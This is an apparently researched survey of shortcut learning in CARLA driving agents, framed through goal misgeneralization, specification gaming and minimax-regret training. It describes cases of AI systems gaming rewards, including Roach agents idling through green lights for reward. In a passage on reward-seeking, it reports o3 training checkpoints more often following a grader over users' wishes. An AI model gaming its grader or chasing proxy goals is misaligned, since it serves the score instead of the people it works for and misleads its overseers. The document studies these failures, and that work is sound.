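Measuring difficulty is a better way to control for it. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) built on Fail2Drive's software to create series of scenarios in which only one measured quantity changes. In one series, fourteen different objects stood half a metre into the lane, one at a time, with about 8 metres of free road beside them. TFv6, Nguyen and colleagues' agent from *LEAD*, drove past twelve of the objects in every run, but did not drive past a vending machine or a plastic chair in two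 of three runs each. The gap was the same width every time, so a narrower gap can't be the reason. Still, this happened in only four of 42 runs, and TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD drove past every object.

A second series gives stronger evidence about TFv6. A vending machine and two waste bins stood at the roadside and reached further into the lane with each version. TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing reached into the lane, but it passed cleanly every time at the deepest intrusion. If difficulty had caused the refusals, they should have become more common as the objects reached further into the lane. Bulat and colleagues suggest that the agent was reacting to the clutter itself.

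A third series of runs also showed that Fail2Drive's expert is an unreliable test of whether a road is passable. A vending machine left at least 2.32 metres free for a car 1.84 metres wide, yet the expert, whose detours are scripted, hit it in all 36 runs. A route the expert completes is solvable, but a route it fails may be solvable too.

The driving score can be misleading here too. Bulat and colleagues used two parked cars to block a road, in four versions ranging from a gap too narrow to pass safely to no gap. SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2 points, while the agents that stopped in every run averaged about 38 to 41. BridgeDrive also never stopped, but it averaged 36.1. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by clearing its blocked roads after 60 seconds, so that an agent that waits can still finish. It also reports the success rate, which counts any collision as a failure.

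TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs between the parked cars, though it had not stopped reliably at Fail2Drive's blocked roads. Perhaps it stops only for some kinds of blockage. It also failed to wait in all 29 cases where it was turning across oncoming traffic and the gaps were too short. An agent that stops correctly in one series of tests may therefore not have learned a general rule about free space.

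Bulat and colleagues also ran the same scenario five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. Three runs of a route, as in Fail2Drive, give only a rough estimate of how well an agent drives it.

### Results of later agents

Newer agents do better on the altered routes than the original seven did, but most lose about as large a share of their successes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiled the first five results in the table. The other two are for agents that researchers retrained or supplemented.

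| Agent | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on altered routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17.2 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6 |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |
| SimLingo, retrained on its own failures | 80.0 | 66.0 | 17.5 |
| BridgeDrive with checks and recovery | 95.3 | 85.3 | 10.5 |

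The average drop is 22.0% for the first five and 22.8% for the original seven. TFv6 leads BevAD by ten percentage points on familiar routes but by only two on altered ones.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) retrained SimLingo on CARLA's training routes with a variant of DAgger, in which an expert took over and supplied corrections around failures. The training included none of Fail2Drive's scenarios. Success on familiar routes hardly changed, but on altered routes it rose from 55% to 66%. At fully blocked roads, the retrained agent slowed down and stopped where the original often kept its speed. Zhong and colleagues think it learned a general habit of stopping when something blocks its path, because the corrections included the moments before a collision. They had also replaced the language model inside SimLingo, which may account for some of the gain, although the new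 version drove about as well as the old one in preliminary tests.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves the driving network unchanged and adds a separate system around it. Extra detectors look for obstacles, and fixed rules check each planned path for collisions and for leaving the road. If every plan fails the check, a language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on the other side. With this system, UniAD's success rate rose from 36.3% to 69.0% on familiar routes and from 27.6% to 69.0% on altered ones, which closed the gap. UniAD also gained LiDAR data, so the comparison isn't between equal sensors, but it suggests that many altered routes are not much harder for a system that explicitly checks whether its path is free. The system still did worst at steering round unfamiliar obstacles, because it often found no manoeuvre that fitted the available space and stopped.

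The highest score needs more caution. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a driving network with programmed skills for tasks such as passing an obstacle. With BridgeDrive as the network, the system succeeded on 96.5% of all 200 routes, familiar and altered together, compared with 85.0% for BridgeDrive alone. However, Huang and colleagues had used 68 of these routes to revise the skills and check the revisions. With another network, AutoMoT, the system succeeded on 82.0% of routes before the revisions and 89.0% afterwards. The 82.0% is the better measure of how it handles unfamiliar scenarios, since the revisions had made some of them familiar. The final version with AutoMoT succeeded on 94.7% of the other 132 routes, but those were easier to begin with (AutoMoT alone succeeded on 68.9% of them, compared with 54.4% of the 68), and they probably include many of the same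 scenario classes.

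## Are driving shortcuts a form of goal misgeneralization?

Only some driving shortcuts fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though training rewarded the intended one. AI safety researchers distinguish this from a loss of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. When PlanT 2.0 swerves around a mailbox that isn't in its way, the failure fits the definition fairly well, because the manoeuvre is skilled but unwanted. A car that repeats its last action and never pulls away from a traffic light hardly fits it at all, because it shows no such skill.

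### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally define the concept in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to a higher reward. The reward function expresses the intended objective. An agent that earns a high reward in training may earn a low one when the environment changes. This is goal misgeneralization if the agent still acts capably in the new environment but appears to maximize a different reward function, which they call its behavioural objective.

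To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed at all, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ, the sequence of situations and actions it goes through. One explanation is an "agent" that tries to maximize some reward function R. The other is a "device" d, a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. Since an observer doesn't know which R or which d to consider, each explanation averages over many candidates:

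p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that something maximizing R would take the path τ, p(τ | d) is the probability that the rule d would produce it, and η is the weight each candidate gets before the observer sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths. The observer can then work out which goals are likely, because the probability of each R given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

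Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability was about 7%. So the definition sorts these paths correctly, but the researchers had constructed them to be clear cases. They also acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, which would certainly include a CARLA town.

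Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a looser definition that covers any learning system, with or without rewards. A model's behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. A model is capable of a task if a little more tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. It is stricter about capability, though, because Langosco and colleagues require only goal-directed behaviour, which an agent might show without being able to reach the intended goal.

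### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

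The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the experiment with another training algorithm. Agents that had seen the coin only in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

The studies differ slightly on how completely the original agents ignored the coin. In the replication, the agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they had apparently been hitting it by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

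Every level ends with a wall, so an agent that runs to the end could be following at least two proxy goals, "move right" or "go to the wall". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Two parts of the agent had learned different proxies, so looking only at the estimated rewards would have suggested the wrong goal.

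Altering a few training levels is not always enough to prevent a shortcut. In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### Three tests for a driving agent

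Shah and colleagues chose their examples of goal misgeneralization by three criteria, which can also be applied to driving agents. The agent should drive as intended in its training situations, since otherwise it may never have learned the task. It should visibly keep its skills in a new situation. And some proxy goal should explain its behavior there.

For driving, the last criterion needs to be stricter, because any single failure is consistent with some goal. If a car hits a wall, for example, one could say it was trying to hit the wall. A proxy goal explains an agent's behaviour only if it fits what the agent does in several new situations that differ from one another. The table applies the criteria to four of the shortcuts.

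| Shortcut | Does the agent drive as intended in familiar situations? | Does it keep its skill in new ones? | Does one proxy goal fit several new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the target point | Yes, it stays on its route | Yes, it steers back to the lane even from the sidewalk | Yes, "reach the next target point" fits displaced cars, distant points beyond bends and points behind an obstacle |
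| Making a detour at traffic cones | Yes, at standard roadworks | Partly: it completes needless detours but fails to avoid obstacles without cones | Partly: "go round the cones" fits altered roadworks and the mailbox, but not blocked roads |
| Driving on once the car is at an angle | Mostly | Unclear, since the evidence comes from frozen scenes | Hardly, since all the evidence concerns one manoeuvre |
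| Repeating the last action | Only on recordings | No, the car may never set off | No, the behaviour leads to no particular outcome |

Target-point steering comes nearest to goal misgeneralization. It resembles an agent's behavior in another game, where Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The keys had been useful for reaching the goal, and the agent came to pursue them for their own sake. Target points are similarly useful for following the route, and TransFuser steers toward them even where the road goes elsewhere.

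But this proxy goal explains only the steering. The agent also slows down for cyclists and stops at red lights, neither of which brings it closer to a target point. Jaeger and colleagues also don't report how often the failures at bends occur, and illustrate them with selected scenes.

It is less clear what counts as keeping a skill with the cones. PlanT 2.0 can make a detour, since it makes one around roadworks in the next lane. To apply Shah and colleagues' definition, we would have to fine-tune the agent briefly on roadworks without cones and see whether it soon learned to avoid the roadworks. If it did, the agent already had the ability and had been applying it to the wrong objects. If it needed as much data as an untrained network, it had never learned to avoid obstacles in general.

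The evidence on the car's angle is weaker. The jump in predicted speed might suggest a goal such as "finish the manoeuvre", but it comes from only four frozen scenes of the same kind. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that many of PlanT 2.0's remaining failures on Bench2Drive occur in obstacle scenarios, so the agent had not fully learned the manoeuvre.

When a driving agent copies its previous action, the failure looks like lost capability rather than goal misgeneralization. A car that stays stopped at a green light isn't bringing about any outcome. Copying can still be a form of goal misgeneralization when it takes skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the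 obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than an agent moving at random. Following the partner took considerable skill, whereas the driving agent just repeats its own last output.

The copying agent's trouble comes from policy-induced shift, but that doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. The agent had created this new situation by destroying the monsters, and it still acted capably in it.

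### Does a driving agent have a goal at all?

Most CARLA agents learn by behaviour cloning and never receive a reward. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of the reward in the new environment, so strictly their definition doesn't apply to these agents. Without a reward, someone has to decide what goal the recordings were supposed to teach, and an observer who is free to choose that goal can make almost any failure look like the pursuit of a wrong one.

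Appealing to the expert's goal doesn't help much. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training driving agents by reinforcement learning, points out that the expert PDM-Lite receives the type and settings of each upcoming scenario from the simulator and has special rules for some scenarios. People want the agent to avoid whatever blocks the lane, but that goal may not describe the program the agent learned from.

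Shah and colleagues would reply that their definition needs only a way of scoring the model, not necessarily a reward. One of their examples is a language model that was given ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In every dialogue, the model had to ask for the values of two unknown variables. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the instructions had said to give the answer once all the values were known. This behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", even though no reinforcement learning was involved.

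This reply seems right, but rewards and recordings still differ. A reward function written in code also applies to situations that were not in training. In CoinRun, it rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever the coin is. With recordings, the correct behavior at roadworks without cones is undefined until an expert drives past some or a person says what the car should do. Nobody would dispute what the car should do there, but it is harder to say what an agent should do after a crash, which the recordings never show. Claiming that the agent pursues the wrong goal after a crash would therefore mean little.

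The other objection is that a rule linking a stimulus to a response needs no goal. "If there are cones, make a detour" would be a device in Langosco and colleagues' terms. The same could even be said of CoinRun, where "keep right and jump over things" is also a rule. Their calculation alone can't determine whether behavior is goal-directed, because the result depends on which devices one allows. In the grid experiment, a device could detect only what was in the square ahead of it, while an agent also had access to its own position. Under that restriction, walking to a fixed square from anywhere on the grid looks goal-directed. If devices had also had access to their position, a simple table of directions would have produced the same paths.

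Shah and colleagues' looser definition, by contrast, is too broad. They count Zech and colleagues' X-ray network as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect the hospital" as its goal. If that network qualifies, so does nearly every competent shortcut, and "goal misgeneralization" means little more than "shortcut".

Neither objection matters much if we name goals in order to predict behaviour. The word "goal" is useful for TransFuser, because saying that it tries to reach the next target point lets us predict both that it will come back from the sidewalk and that it will cut a bend, although these require very different steering. This description also suggests a test like the permeable wall. If researchers put a target point in a car park beside the road, an agent that only uses target points to find its lane should stay on the road, and one that pursues them should leave it. For PlanT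 2.0, the word is optional, because "make a detour when there are cones" predicts at least as much as any goal would. For a copying agent it is misleading, because "repeat the last action" predicts more than a goal would.

### Why better perception doesn't repair a wrong rule

The distinction also affects how to repair an agent. On Gerstenecker and colleagues' altered routes, PlanT 2.0 failed at roadworks without cones even though it was given every object's exact position. The error arose in turning that information into a path, so a better camera or detector would not have helped. TransFuser likewise cut across a bend that it had mapped quite accurately.

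PlanT 2.0 also has an ordinary failure. In one CARLA scenario, oncoming vehicles drift slightly into the agent's lane, and on some rural roads a fence leaves it little room to move over. The expert takes the fence into account. PlanT 2.0 receives no information about fences, and its road map, with a resolution of 50 centimetres, is too coarse to make up for this, so it repeatedly hit the fence. More input could help, since nothing suggests that the agent had learned a wrong rule about fences. Two collisions with stationary objects can therefore need opposite fixes, even though a driving score counts them the same.

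Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that a repair aimed at the wrong kind of failure can do harm. They imagine a policy with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that judges how good that outcome would be. Better predictions normally make the policy more competent, but if the judgments are systematically wrong, better predictions only make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

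The driving agents don't have two such separate parts, so the argument applies to them only loosely. An agent that steered towards target points more precisely would still cut the bend, perhaps more reliably. With the cones, better perception is more likely to be useless than harmful, though it would harm an agent that had been missing some distant cones in other lanes and would now react to them. Better perception still helps an agent that responds to the right things but sometimes fails to detect them, as TransFuser++ did with some of the unfamiliar obstacles on the altered routes.

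### Specification gaming

An agent can also misbehave through specification gaming, in which it does well on a flawed objective or score in a way its designers did not want. According to Shah and colleagues, the feedback in such cases is incorrect, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is correct but fits more than one goal. The reward usually shows which has happened. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that games its reward scores highly while misbehaving, whereas one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly.

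Slow driving on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 is a form of specification gaming. The rules did not penalize it, so an agent could gain time to react without lowering its score. But cloned agents did not learn to drive slowly from the score, which is not used in their training. TransFuser drove slowly because its expert did. When Jaeger and colleagues doubled the expert's speed in 2023, mainly to finish their evaluations faster, the network's predicted speeds went up to the new maximum. If anyone gamed the score, it was the people who chose the expert's speed, perhaps unintentionally.

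Agents trained by reinforcement learning do learn from a score, so they can exploit it directly. *CaRL* describes an example from Roach, an earlier agent of this type. Part of Roach's reward, given at every moment, was for driving at a desired speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earned this reward for as long as the light stayed red. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and green for short ones, and some of the agents learned to stand still through the green phase and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this later in training, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual, as if to catch the next red.

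Jaeger and colleagues replaced this with a reward that pays only for progress. At each step the CaRL agent earns

reward = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T,

where the penalty factors are 1 unless the agent does something like speeding, and T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and otherwise 0. A major infraction also ends the drive. Since a route can be completed only once, the total reward is limited and waiting earns nothing. After training on 300 million samples, CaRL reached a driving score of 64 on Longest6 v2, which was 42 points more than Roach.

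A sound reward closes the loophole but doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization, which occurred in CoinRun even though the reward was sound. Drivers trained by reinforcement learning could in principle supply clearer cases than cloned ones, because their intended objective is written down. Waiting at green lights doesn't count, because the reward function encouraged it. CaRL's score doesn't provide a clear case either, since Longest6 v2 leaves out CARLA's newer scenarios, including the roadworks. Think2Drive, another such driver, scores 91.85 on Bench2Drive, but that benchmark can't reveal a reliance on cones. To get a clear case, researchers would have to train such a driver where a proxy always accompanies success, then test it where the two are separated and check that it competently follows the proxy.

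### Training on the situations that separate proxy and goal

All of these tests depend on situations where following the proxy leads to different behaviour from following the intended rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these distinguishing situations precisely and uses them to change how an agent trains.

They call each possible version of an environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than an amount C. For example, a mouse's true goal might be to find cheese in a maze, while the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, and a level with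 the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards.

Ordinary training aims to maximize the average reward over the training levels, but in practice it can stop short of the maximum by up to some small tolerance ε. Their first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, a policy that pursues only the proxy can fall within this tolerance. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and both α and ε are 1%. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 1 point on 1% of the levels, or 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. If every later level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same mouse can then fall short by more than 0.5 on average. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy.

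The remedy is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and what the policy actually earns:

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here V(π, θ) is the average reward of policy π in level θ, and π′ ranges over all policies. The agent tries to minimize its highest regret, an objective called minimax regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can always choose levels with the cheese far from the corner, and the mouse's regret is then large however rare those levels were. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best possible on this objective is also within ε of the best reward after any shift to other levels in the same collection.

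Regret is a better guide for choosing levels than low reward. An adversary that looked for low rewards might choose levels that no policy can solve. Those levels have zero regret, and the agent would learn nothing about the proxy from them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three small grid worlds. In the first, the mouse's cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and measured performance on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents misgeneralized until α was about 1% in the dish game and about 10% in the corner and key games. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would not have been enough in those last two games, so a percentage of altered examples that works in one environment may not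 work in another.

All the regret-based methods kept the mouse on the right goal in the corner game at 1%. The strongest version, which also edits levels to produce similar ones and was given the exact best reward for each level, worked in all three games at every positive α tested. But a program can rarely calculate the best possible reward. When this version estimated it from the best result so far, it did worse in the key game than ordinary training, because agents seldom achieved a high reward in the distinguishing levels and so the estimated regret was too low.

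The adversary also needs distinguishing levels. If α is zero, it can find them only if its edits can create them. α is zero for an agent trained on CARLA's standard roadworks, because they always have cones. An adversary that moved the roadworks to other streets or changed the traffic would never expose the shortcut. It would need to be able to remove the cones, and someone would have to think of allowing that edit.

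A language model might suggest such edits. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, described the maze game to GPT-4 Turbo, showed it sample runs and asked how the training could fail to teach the right goal. 80% of its responses identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then had it compare pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and used a reward learned from its preferences for the last third of training. Performance on new mazes improved for seven of the ten training regions they compared, but not when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place. The last third of training used the agent's original mazes, where rewards for finding the cheese and for reaching the corner still favoured the same behaviour.

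For driving, a regret-based method would also need an estimate of the best possible score on each route. The rule-based expert's score is the obvious candidate, but the expert fails on some passable routes. An agent that failed in the same way on one of those routes would have an estimated regret of zero.

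## Do more data, pretrained models or stated reasoning remove shortcuts?

The regret-based method helps only if someone thinks of the edits that separate a proxy from the intended rule. Nobody would need to find those edits if shortcuts disappeared as datasets grew, or as driving agents drew on knowledge from large models trained outside driving. Many recent agents also state a reason for each manoeuvre, which would make shortcuts easy to spot if the stated reason were the real one.

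### Quantity and variety

Adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't change the correlations in the data. The inertia problem even got worse with more hours of driving, whereas in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to counter the shortcut.

The number of frames can matter little. Zimmerlin and colleagues used a filter to remove half the frames from their dataset, then trained for twice as many passes so that the network still received about the same number of updates. On the secret routes of the official Leaderboard, the agent scored 5.6 with the filter and 5.2 without it.

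Frames in which the expert changes speed or path made up about 40% of the data before filtering and about 80% after. But the filter can't add situations the expert never met, so if all the roadworks in the full dataset have cones, all the roadworks in the filtered dataset will too. The same researchers also changed how the expert brakes for pedestrians. Unlike the filter, this change altered which cue a network could learn from the recordings.

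Training PlanT 2.0 without Town13 lowered its score from 28.6 to 13.4, a drop that is harder to interpret. The number of training samples stayed the same, and Gerstenecker and colleagues offer two explanations: less familiarity with the test town and less variety in the remaining data. The drop is large compared with the variation between training seeds (a standard deviation of 2.9 for both versions). Route completion fell only from 90.6% to 83.4%, so most of the loss came from additional infractions rather than from getting stuck. TransFuser++ lost a similar proportion of its score without Town13, from 4.94 to 2.12.

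To separate the two explanations, one could keep Town13 and remove an equally large and varied part of the data from other towns. If the score fell just as far, variety would be the reason. If it hardly fell, the agent had been relying on familiarity with Town13. We would still learn little about cones from either result, because variety removes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut depends on, and roadworks look the same in every CARLA town.

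### Proxies that work everywhere

Adding more situations to a dataset may not weaken a proxy that is useful in nearly all of them, such as target points. A dataset with twenty kinds of roadworks would probably stop an agent from relying on cones, but the expert would still pass through every target point. Jaeger and colleagues weakened the target-point shortcut with shifted camera views, which taught the agent another way to return to its lane.

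A similar concern exists about language models trained by reinforcement learning, though there it is mostly a prediction. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker, meaning that it habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. Its toy model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. The expected reward in one training environment is then

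expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of the others. The essay calls l the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in that environment but may not work elsewhere.

Training changes p and l together. On the toy model's log-odds scale, the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p)(s − l) with respect to p and (1 − p)·l(1 − l) with respect to l. If p is 0.001, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4, the slopes are about 0.0002 and 0.24, so the pressure to improve the local skill is 1,200 times as strong as the pressure to increase reward-seeking. In a single environment, l will probably catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking will then have no advantage.

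With many environments, the outcome can change. If reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to all the others, and local skills don't carry over at all, N environments multiply the first slope by N and leave the second unchanged. The two slopes are equal at about 1,200 environments, or about 12,000 if p starts ten times lower. This is a rough calculation, but in the essay's simulations too, a tendency that starts out rarer requires more environments before it takes over.

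The essay calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the strict division into two kinds of attempt, and recommends testing them before developing the model further. One reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over between environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour many kinds of general strategy, most of them presumably harmless.

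Two more recent papers put the theory on a more general footing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread although the reward does not target it. They arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

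change in the average trait = Cov(w, z).

Here z indicates whether an answer has the trait, and w is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader, and training makes those answers 1.2 times as likely because they tend to earn more reward. The share rises to 12%, whether or not mentioning the grader caused the higher reward. Estimates from this equation closely matched the measured changes in language models that the researchers trained.

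Evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this result with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both experiments compare models before and after more training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

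This work gives a reason for caution about driving agents, although none of it involves driving and a cloned agent receives no reward that it could learn to seek. Training on more varied data may remove the proxies that work only in some settings and leave those that work everywhere. A test that only adds more scenarios could miss the remaining proxies.

### Pretrained models on altered routes

A vision-language model is a network trained on large collections of images and text, mostly unrelated to driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) adapts such a network to also output a path for the car. The original network has probably seen pictures of deer and brick walls, so one might expect a VLA to cope better when they appear on a CARLA road.

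Results on Fail2Drive give little support for this. SimLingo, which contains a pretrained model, succeeded almost a third less often on altered routes than on familiar ones. BLUE, by Ling and colleagues, keeps SimLingo's network unchanged and adds a very small one that decides at each frame whether to generate text before choosing a path. This raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on familiar routes and 4.0 points on altered ones. The gap between the two kinds of route stayed about the same, at 24.3 points for SimLingo and 25.0 for BLUE, so BLUE drives better but is no less sensitive to the alterations.

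BevAD, which was trained without language labels, does about as well as BLUE on familiar routes, but its success rate on altered routes is almost ten percentage points higher. BevAD has six cameras and BLUE has one, so this doesn't show that using a language model does harm. But if pretraining helped a lot in unfamiliar situations, the benefit should be visible in this comparison.

Perhaps pretraining helps an agent recognize an object but not decide what to do about it. The agent still learns how to respond to objects from the expert's recordings, in which only certain objects required a detour. PlanT 2.0 had the same difficulty even though it received perfect information about every object.

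Training on driving data may also damage what the pretrained model knew. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects affect the car, using 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. A green light that lets the car proceed is labelled active. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because one step would make them relevant, and a van parked out of the way is a distractor. The paper tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. Random guessing would score 45.8%.

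The general models scored 62.9 to 70.6%, and the driving models 24.1 to 69.3%. Four driving models shared a language network with one of the general models, and each scored lower than that model, by between 2.3 percentage points (OpenREAD) and 33.7 (Alpamayo-1.5). The driving models also tended to do worse on distractors than on active objects, by 6.8 points on average, while the general models tended to do better on distractors. Getting a distractor wrong means treating a conspicuous but irrelevant object as important, as PlanT 2.0 did with the mailbox.

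Some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than weaker causal understanding. Chembu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find a "yes", "no" or letter in it, and training a model to output paths may have made it worse at answering in that format. That would help explain why four models scored below chance. The researchers attribute the differences between driving models to the rewards used in training, but four pairs are too few to rule out data and design as causes.

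A model's accuracy on the questions was also a poor guide to its driving. Across the 13 models, the correlation between that accuracy and error in the predicted path was −0.1, too weak for the question scores to be used to pick the best planner. With so few models, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

### Changing a model's stated reasons

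Many VLAs write a short justification before they output a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". If the path depends on this text, changing the text should change the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, using 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds written annotations to nuScenes, and 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

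The researchers let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model continue from the edited version with the same images. In one kind of edit, another language model rewrote the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". In others, a fixed template negated the decision, or a decision from a different scene replaced it. They also deleted the text altogether. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they measured how far each edit moved the path and subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase:

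effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original).

The distance is the average gap between corresponding points on two paths from the same model. The table gives the mean effect in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
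|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changed more when its written reasoning was missing than when that reasoning recommended something else. The same was true of ORION, whose planner receives an internal summary instead of the text. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length had almost as large an effect as deleting it, so the model's path seems to depend more on the usual kind of text being present than on the particular advice in it.

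The text had more influence on Alpamayo-1.5. All three changes to its decision moved the path by about half a metre or more, although deleting the text had almost no effect. According to Manalu and colleagues, the model differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in that it received additional reinforcement learning, so training may be able to strengthen the text's influence. Even the largest effect, however, was only about a fifth of that of blanking the cameras.

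That comparison is demanding, because blank images are far more disruptive than one false sentence. A model also should not always follow its text. If the images show a pedestrian and someone inserts "the path is clear", a safe driver would ignore the sentence. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model drives badly, but it does mean that the text had little influence on the model's path.

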